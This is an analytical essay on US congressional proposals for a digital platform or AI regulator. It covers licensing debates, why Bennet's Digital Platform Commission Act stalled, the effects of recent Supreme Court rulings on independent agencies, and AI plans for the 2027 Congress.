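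A future Commission could also try to create a license through its general rulemaking power. It might argue that keeping algorithms safe, which is one of its purposes, requires reviewing them before release. It would probably lose in court, because the Supreme Court held in 2022 that agencies need clear authorization from Congress for decisions of major economic and political significance. Requiring a license to release AI would very likely be such a decision.

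### A small company with a powerful model

Suppose a company with 40 employees has trained a model that can help design new biological agents. The company plans to sell access to a few hundred businesses, and it runs no social network or marketplace.

Under Altman's plan, the company would need a license despite being small. He wanted to exempt start-ups and open-source projects only if their models fell below the threshold, and he gave this ability as an example of what should be above it. Since he proposed licensing development as well as release, the company should arguably have applied before it trained the model. If the law based the threshold on computing power instead, a company with an unusually efficient training method might not need a license.

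Blumenthal and Hawley's framework has no exemption for small firms and would also cover the company as the developer of a sophisticated general-purpose model. The company would have to register, show that it had the required programs, and possibly go through an audit. If its own tests showed the model was dangerous, the framework would not clearly stop the release, but the company could face lawsuits afterward.

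Warren and Graham's bill would not require the company to get a license, because the company is far from dominant. But the bill's privacy title has no size requirement. Lenhart points out that smaller for-profit AI companies would still owe a duty of care, which would bar them from designing a service in a way likely to cause physical, economic or psychological injury, among other harms. She found the text unclear on whether the duty applies to nonprofit developers, which are common in open-source AI.

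Bennet's bill would probably do the least. The company may not be a platform, since its customers don't interact with each other. If it is one, it might qualify for the small-business exclusion. It could not be systemically important without significant engagement among its users, so any rules on audits and explainability would not apply. If the company were a platform and too large for the exclusion, the Commission could write general rules for it and punish violations, but would have no right to see the model first.

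If a social network with 100 million users added a fairly weak chatbot, Bennet's Commission would almost certainly designate the network as systemically important, and Warren and Graham's would probably require it to have a license. Altman's agency would ignore the chatbot. Bennet, Warren and Graham would regulate companies with a large reach, while Altman would regulate AI with dangerous abilities, and there is no particular reason for the two to coincide. Marcus is in between. His rule of thumb about 100 million people would let the 40-person company release its model, but he also wanted an outside agency to check AutoGPT, an open-source program that let AI act on the internet, for cybersecurity risks before release.

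Bennet could bring the small company under his bill by changing "and" to "or" in the definition and letting the Commission designate companies for what their models can do. The Commission could then demand audits and risk assessments. To let it stop a dangerous release, Bennet would need to add something like a license, and he would then have to answer the main argument against licensing.

### Whether licenses protect incumbents

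Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group that the Koch brothers founded, made that argument in the week of the hearing in *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*. The group argued that licenses impose compliance costs that keep new companies out, which makes the industry more concentrated. It said Altman could easily support a license because OpenAI was already established and had billions of dollars behind it, while a better start-up might deliberately stay small to avoid the costs of growing.

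OpenAI's support is a reason for suspicion, but it is better evidence of who expected to benefit than of whether a license would make AI safer. Some of Altman's other testimony is more useful to his critics. He told Hawley he wanted to build on the standards OpenAI had developed and used for releasing GPT-4. If a regulator adopted one company's existing practices as the test, that company would pass at little extra cost and everyone else would have to catch up. When Booker asked about the dangers of concentration, Altman said it also had benefits, because a government would have fewer companies to watch. He added that consumers needed enough companies to have a choice.

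Altman answered the charge of protectionism by pointing to a capability threshold for licensing. He told Welch that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that one of the main dangers of regulation was a burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. Quartz reported that he thought it important to let companies and open-source projects develop models below "a significant capability threshold". Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told senators in September 2023 that licensing was "indispensable" in high-risk situations, though it would not solve every problem. He compared it to a driver's license, which makes licensing sound easier than it would be, since nearly every adult can get a driver's license and a test for a frontier AI model might take months. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor, so Smith's support doesn't do much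 to answer the complaint that licensing would protect incumbents.

The threshold protects start-ups that are behind OpenAI but not one that catches up, and that is the start-up that matters most for competition. Warren and Graham avoid this problem by licensing only companies that are already dominant, and Lenhart credits them with addressing the worry about competition. But their plan lets the 40-person company release its model without a license. Any plan that makes that company wait for approval will burden a possible rival to OpenAI, so the choice depends on how dangerous the model is likely to be. In 2023 neither side had much evidence about that. Lenhart had not decided whether she supported licensing. She was glad that regulators approve drugs and medical devices in advance, but thought online services had too many uses, and changed too often, for the comparison to be straightforward.

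The argument that licensing keeps out new companies mostly doesn't apply to Bennet's bill, because nobody would need the Commission's approval to start. The argument that regulation gives companies a reason to stay small does apply. A growing platform would lose the small-business exclusion at some size, and would face more rules if the Commission designated it.

Americans for Prosperity also called licensing a "backhanded attempt to license speech" and worried that officials might refuse a license to a chatbot from TUSK, a conservative search engine. This objection applies less strongly to Bennet's Commission, which would not issue licenses but could still put pressure on a platform through investigations and large fines. Altman's support for licensing is not evidence against Bennet's bill. Welch mentioned the bill at the hearing, but Altman did not endorse it there, and the agency he described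 would have had the power to license, which Bennet's lacks.

The group's remaining argument, which applies fully to Bennet's bill, was that existing law already covers AI companies. It cited a joint statement from April 2023 in which the Justice Department, the FTC and two other agencies promised to enforce that law, and it thought further rules would only add confusion. Bennet's bill addresses this concern by requiring agencies to coordinate. The Commission would have to sign agreements with the FTC, the FCC and the Justice Department on overlapping work, and any federal agency investigating the effects of platforms on competition, consumers or democracy would have to consult it. This might prevent contradictory orders, but it would also add a step for agencies that can act alone today.

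### Later positions

Altman's emphasis had changed by the time he returned to the Senate in May 2025. He told senators that the United States needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and Fortune (2025) called the testimony "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance. He had already raised the concern about speed in 2023, when Welch asked about the perils of an agency and Altman first answered that it might slow American industry and let China get ahead. The change in emphasis is some evidence against the theory that he wanted licensing to protect OpenAI from competitors, since OpenAI was still an incumbent in 2025 and had as much to gain from that protection. But Congress had also lost interest in licensing by then, so OpenAI had little reason to keep asking for it.

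Warren and Graham's bill expired at the end of the congressional term in January 2025. LegiScan's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) shows no action after the Senate sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced.

Blumenthal had hoped to turn his framework with Hawley into a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023). In September 2025 the two senators introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Its main requirement, according to MacKenzie in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, is that developers of advanced AI submit their systems for testing before release or face penalties. The tests would assess the risks that someone could turn a system into a weapon or that people could lose control of it. The Energy Department would gather data from the tests to guide later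 oversight, possibly including a full regulatory framework.

Hawley and Blumenthal had therefore dropped the new agency and kept the check before release, nearly the reverse of Bennet's design. Using an existing department avoids spending years setting up a commission, and the Energy Department already employs weapons scientists and runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers. The department is not independent of the president, but Bennet's Commission might not be either, since the FTC lost its protection in June 2026. If the 40-person company's model counted as advanced, the company would have to submit it for testing before selling access to anyone.

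## Why the bill stalled

Neither version of the Digital Platform Commission Act reached a committee vote. Bennet introduced the first, S. 4201, without a cosponsor on May 12, 2022, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee the same day. Welch's House version went to three committees at once and advanced no further. The 2023 bill, S. 1671, had Welch as its only cosponsor and also went to the Commerce Committee. LegiScan lists no action on either Senate bill after the day it was introduced. The 2023 bill expired when the congressional term ended in January 2025, and neither senator appears to have reintroduced it since.

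Democrats ran the Commerce Committee in those years. Maria Cantwell of Washington was its chair, and Welch joined in 2023. John Hickenlooper, Colorado's other Democratic senator, led the subcommittee on consumer protection. He said in September 2023 that he was still gathering information about whether to create a new regulator, and he never cosponsored Bennet's bill.

### The appeals to Schumer

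Bennet also appealed to Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, who had the most say over which bills reached the Senate floor. Schumer was running his own process for AI legislation with two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and a Democrat, Martin Heinrich. In the fall of 2023 they held nine private forums with more than 150 executives, researchers and advocates.

Six days after the first forum, Bennet (2023) wrote to Schumer that "this moment requires a new federal agency". He compared the Commission's powers to those of the FCC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. He argued that an independent regulator could turn Schumer's general principles into rules and revise them as the technology developed.

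Warren and Graham joined the campaign in a second letter, dated January 23, 2024. Bennet, Welch and colleagues (2024) argued that separate laws on privacy, competition and online safety would leave gaps, and that rich companies would exploit any division of oversight among several agencies. They thought it would be a mistake to "fixate on AI" and ignore the industry's other harms. Graham's signature shows that a new digital regulator had some Republican support. But the four senators asked only for "a new agency" and did not choose between their two bills. They disagreed on basic matters, such as whether a large platform should need a license, and did not produce a joint bill.

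The second letter also came late. On the day the four senators signed it, Communications Daily's *Senate Committees Take Lead After Schumer Wraps Up AI Forums* (2024) reported that the detailed work was moving to the committees. Cantwell told the outlet that her Commerce Committee expected to advance legislation. In July 2024 the committee approved several AI bills, including one to give a legal basis to the AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside an existing standards agency, but it took no action on Bennet's bill.

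Two months earlier, Schumer's Senate AI Working Group had published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which recommended at least $32 billion a year in non-defense spending on AI innovation and did not propose a new regulator. The group asked committees to look for gaps in existing law, make sure that current regulators could get the information they needed, and place requirements on high-risk uses case by case. *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the document contained few explicit guardrails. The group was open to some of Bennet's aims, though not to a new regulator as the means. Its roadmap encouraged committees to consider requiring companies to account for risks to children when designing products, which overlaps with the design code in his bill.

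### Which explanations hold up

The best documented reason for the stall is that the senators in charge of AI policy preferred to use existing agencies. Eleven days before Bennet's first letter, Communications Daily's *Senate Intelligence Preps Hearing on Potential AI, Election Security Policies* (2023) reported that Rounds, Heinrich and Young were not convinced that AI needed a separate regulator. Heinrich said Congress was generally "wary" of creating new departments and should work out how to use the tools it had. Rounds wanted light regulation to keep development in the United States. Young did not rule out a new technology regulator, but thought a coordinator in the White House was more likely. All three stated these doubts before the first forum and later wrote the roadmap with a fourth senator.

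They were talking about AI, while Welch told the same outlet that he wanted an agency for the whole technology sector because Congress could not take a "whack-a-mole" approach. His argument seems unlikely to have won them over, since they already doubted a narrower agency. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Commerce Committee, raised the more practical question of how a new agency would affect the FCC, the SEC, the Defense Department and every other agency with some authority over AI.

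Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who was open to a new agency, blamed the House's Republican majority, which he told Communications Daily was unlikely to "create anything new for the federal government". He was probably right, and a Senate chair has less reason to spend time on a bill that the House will ignore. But this cannot explain why Bennet's first bill stalled in 2022, when Democrats controlled both chambers. He introduced it less than eight months before that Congress ended, and even popular technology bills struggled that year. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would have stopped dominant platforms from favoring their own products, with votes from both parties, but the full Senate never voted on it.

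The bill had no Republican cosponsor, but how much that mattered can only be inferred. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, and Democrats had a majority of 51 in 2023, so Bennet would have needed at least nine Republicans. However, Warren and Graham's bill had a Republican sponsor from the start and got no further. The shortage of Democratic cosponsors may better explain why Bennet's bill stalled. A committee chair can advance a bill without the other party, but 49 of the 51 senators in the majority did not sign this one, including the chairs of the committee and subcommittee responsible for it.

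There is less evidence that the rival bill did any harm. Warren and Graham's bill went to the Judiciary Committee, so supporters of a new agency had to persuade two sets of senators and decide which version to back. But neither committee seems to have held back because of the other, and the joint letter suggests that the sponsors saw each other as allies. A single bill would have looked stronger, but it would still have had to get past Schumer's group.

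Republican control of Congress and the White House from January 2025 explains why nobody revived the bill, though not why it failed in the first place. Ted Cruz, who took over the Commerce Committee, wanted to let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. In March 2026, the Trump administration's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommended that Congress "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", favoring existing regulators and industry-led standards instead. It also supports age checks and protective features on AI services that children are likely to use, so those parts of Bennet's bill might have a better chance without the Commission.

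### Two Supreme Court rulings

The Supreme Court has since weakened the bill's design. In June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, it ended a 40-year-old rule that judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so judges now decide for themselves what the law means. Bennet's bill sends appeals against the Commission's decisions to the federal courts of appeals and requires them to apply section 706 of title 5, the provision the Court interpreted in *Loper Bright*.

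The Commission could decide that a company offering only a chatbot is a digital platform, despite the "and" in the bill's definition. Under the old rule, the company would have had to show that this reading was unreasonable. Now it would only have to persuade the judges that another reading was better, and the strict wording supports the company's case.

The ruling does less damage to the process of designating systemically important platforms. Congress can still expressly let an agency define a term, and the bill does this for the national impacts a platform must have to be designated. Bennet could add a similar clause to the definition of a platform, but that would strengthen the complaint that he leaves too much for the Commission to decide.

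*Trump v. Slaughter* is harder to address by redrafting the bill. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, saying her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law creating the FTC allowed him to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this restriction was unconstitutional. It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision on which independent commissions had relied (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

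The bill has no clause protecting commissioners from removal for the ruling to strike down. The laws behind the FCC and the SEC, the two models Bennet named to Schumer, have none either, but courts had generally assumed that those commissioners were protected. In 2023 Bennet could have hoped that courts would assume the same about his Commission, or he could have written the protection into his bill. Neither would work now, because Congress may not protect members of a multi-member agency that exercises executive power from removal, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), a law firm's summary of the decision. Bennet's Commission would exercise that power whenever it issued a rule, ordered a company to stop a practice or imposed a fine.

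The bill's other safeguards don't make up for this. The bill limits each party to three commissioners, but it also sets the quorum at three and lets the remaining members use all of the Commission's powers when seats are empty. A president could dismiss both commissioners from the other party, leave their seats vacant, and run the Commission with three members of his own party. Trump did something similar at the FTC, where he dismissed Slaughter and the other Democrat, leaving only Republicans. Gibson Dunn expects the ruling to make policy more volatile from one administration to the next, which supports Neil Chilson's prediction of "policy ping pong".

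The Court treated the Federal Reserve separately, declined to rule on the judges of specialized courts such as the Tax Court, and left open whether Congress can protect officials in its own agencies. A commission that writes and enforces rules for private companies doesn't seem to fit any of these possible exceptions. A research-only body might fit the last one, but it would lack the powers Bennet wanted a regulator to have.

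The Commission's fines might also face a legal challenge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants are entitled to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. A platform facing a large fine would almost certainly demand a jury too, and the bill does not clearly provide for one.

### Supporters return to the design

Public Knowledge, which had helped to inspire the bill, started working on some of these problems before the Court decided *Slaughter*. In July 2024 it held a workshop for 25 experts on how to design a digital regulator, and Tom Wheeler took part. Harold Feld and Lisa Macpherson, the group's policy director, then wrote the paper *Building the Digital Platform Commission*. In April 2025 Public Knowledge announced its main recommendation, an independent commission, similar to the FCC, with broad powers over competition and consumer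 protection.

Broadband Breakfast's *Public Knowledge Pushes for Digital Platform Regulator* (2025) reported that Feld and Macpherson acknowledged the difficulties created by *Loper Bright* and the dismissals at the FTC. Workshop participants had thought that commissions generally follow procedure more carefully than ordinary executive agencies, especially when members of the minority party are present, but that an executive agency might act faster. *Slaughter* removes much of the commission's advantage, because the president can now dismiss the minority members. Five commissioners would still have to vote, but dissenters could publish their reasons only for as long as the president kept them in office.

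Some participants suggested a research body that would set standards and promote transparency without enforcing anything. Most wanted a regulator that could write rules, enforce them and do research. Participants also disagreed about whether privacy should move to the new regulator or stay with the FTC. The case for Mark MacCarthy's fallback of starting with the FTC is stronger after *Slaughter*, since a new commission would be no more independent than the FTC.

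Experts met again on February 25, 2026, at a summit organized by institutes at George Washington University and Vanderbilt University. Feld and Gene Kimmelman, one of Wheeler's co-authors, were among them. The organizers had found more than 20 proposals for a new digital regulator or studies of such proposals, but *A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026) still listed basic questions as open. These included whether a commission or a single director should run the agency, how its work could survive a change of president, and how it could avoid capture. Lenhart and Ramzanali also asked whether it should license companies, a power that Bennet had left out, and what kind of rules could support testing before release.

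Lenhart and Ramzanali's questions about funding point to a weakness in Bennet's bill unrelated to the Supreme Court. Congress would have to approve the budget every year, so a hostile majority could withhold the Commission's funding without repealing the law. Lenhart and Ramzanali suggest studying alternatives such as the fees that drug companies pay to the FDA. Fees would partly answer Marshall Van Alstyne's worry that platforms can outspend their regulator, but they would also make the regulator depend on those platforms for its budget, which could make capture more likely.

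### The new Congress

By the fall of 2026, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas had replaced Bennet's as the most prominent plan for a new agency. Presented on September 23, it would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause development of the most advanced systems until the department had written safety rules, and those systems would then need federal approval before deployment. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

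This is much closer to licensing than anything in Bennet's bill, and it covers AI itself rather than platforms. A cabinet department also avoids the *Slaughter* problem, since nobody expects it to be independent of the president. But the current administration would run the department and opposes mandatory rules for AI, so the department's leaders could write weak rules or approve everything.

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, had campaigned for an independent agency to police AI companies. Most of the party's plans are narrower. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story, lists plans for independent testing of advanced models, liability for the harm they cause, and protection from the electricity costs of data centers. *AI panic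 sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were already pressing congressional leaders in September for a vote on their own AI bill.

Hickenlooper has taken positions on much of AI policy since 2023, but apparently not on a regulator. In a November 19 letter to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the Maryland Democrat challenging Schumer for majority leader, Hickenlooper (2026) asked for a "day-one plan" that would include outside evaluation of AI and rules to hold companies accountable. He suggested a Senate select committee on AI but did not mention a new agency.

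Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers, mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, and a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, quotes him as saying that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI. Bennet had made the same complaint in 2023 and concluded that Congress should delegate the work, whereas Van Hollen wants Congress to become better at it. Schumer's spokesperson promised comprehensive legislation without giving details.

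Any regulator Democrats created now would answer to Trump until January 2029, while a joint committee or an Office of Technology Assessment would answer to Congress. That gives them a reason for caution that they didn't have in 2023, but it is only a guess that this influenced the three senators, since none of them mentioned it. Their plans may still lead to an agency. If Congress requires independent evaluations, someone has to set the standards, decide who is qualified to evaluate a model, and act when a model fails. Van Hollen also wants a "long-term regulatory framework", which could include a regulator.

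Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that legislation would need to survive a veto from an administration that favors light regulation, and saw this as an opportunity for modest rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, so an override would need at least 11 Republican senators.

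Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, was more optimistic. He told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition, and that Democrats could attach AI rules to bills Congress must pass every year. A testing requirement would probably be easier to attach than a five-member commission with its own budget, staff and advisory council.

Bennet lost the Democratic primary for governor of Colorado in June 2026, but he can reintroduce his bill because his Senate term lasts until January 3, 2029. Trump's term ends 17 days later, so unless Bennet wins another term, any version that passes while he is in the Senate would go to Trump.
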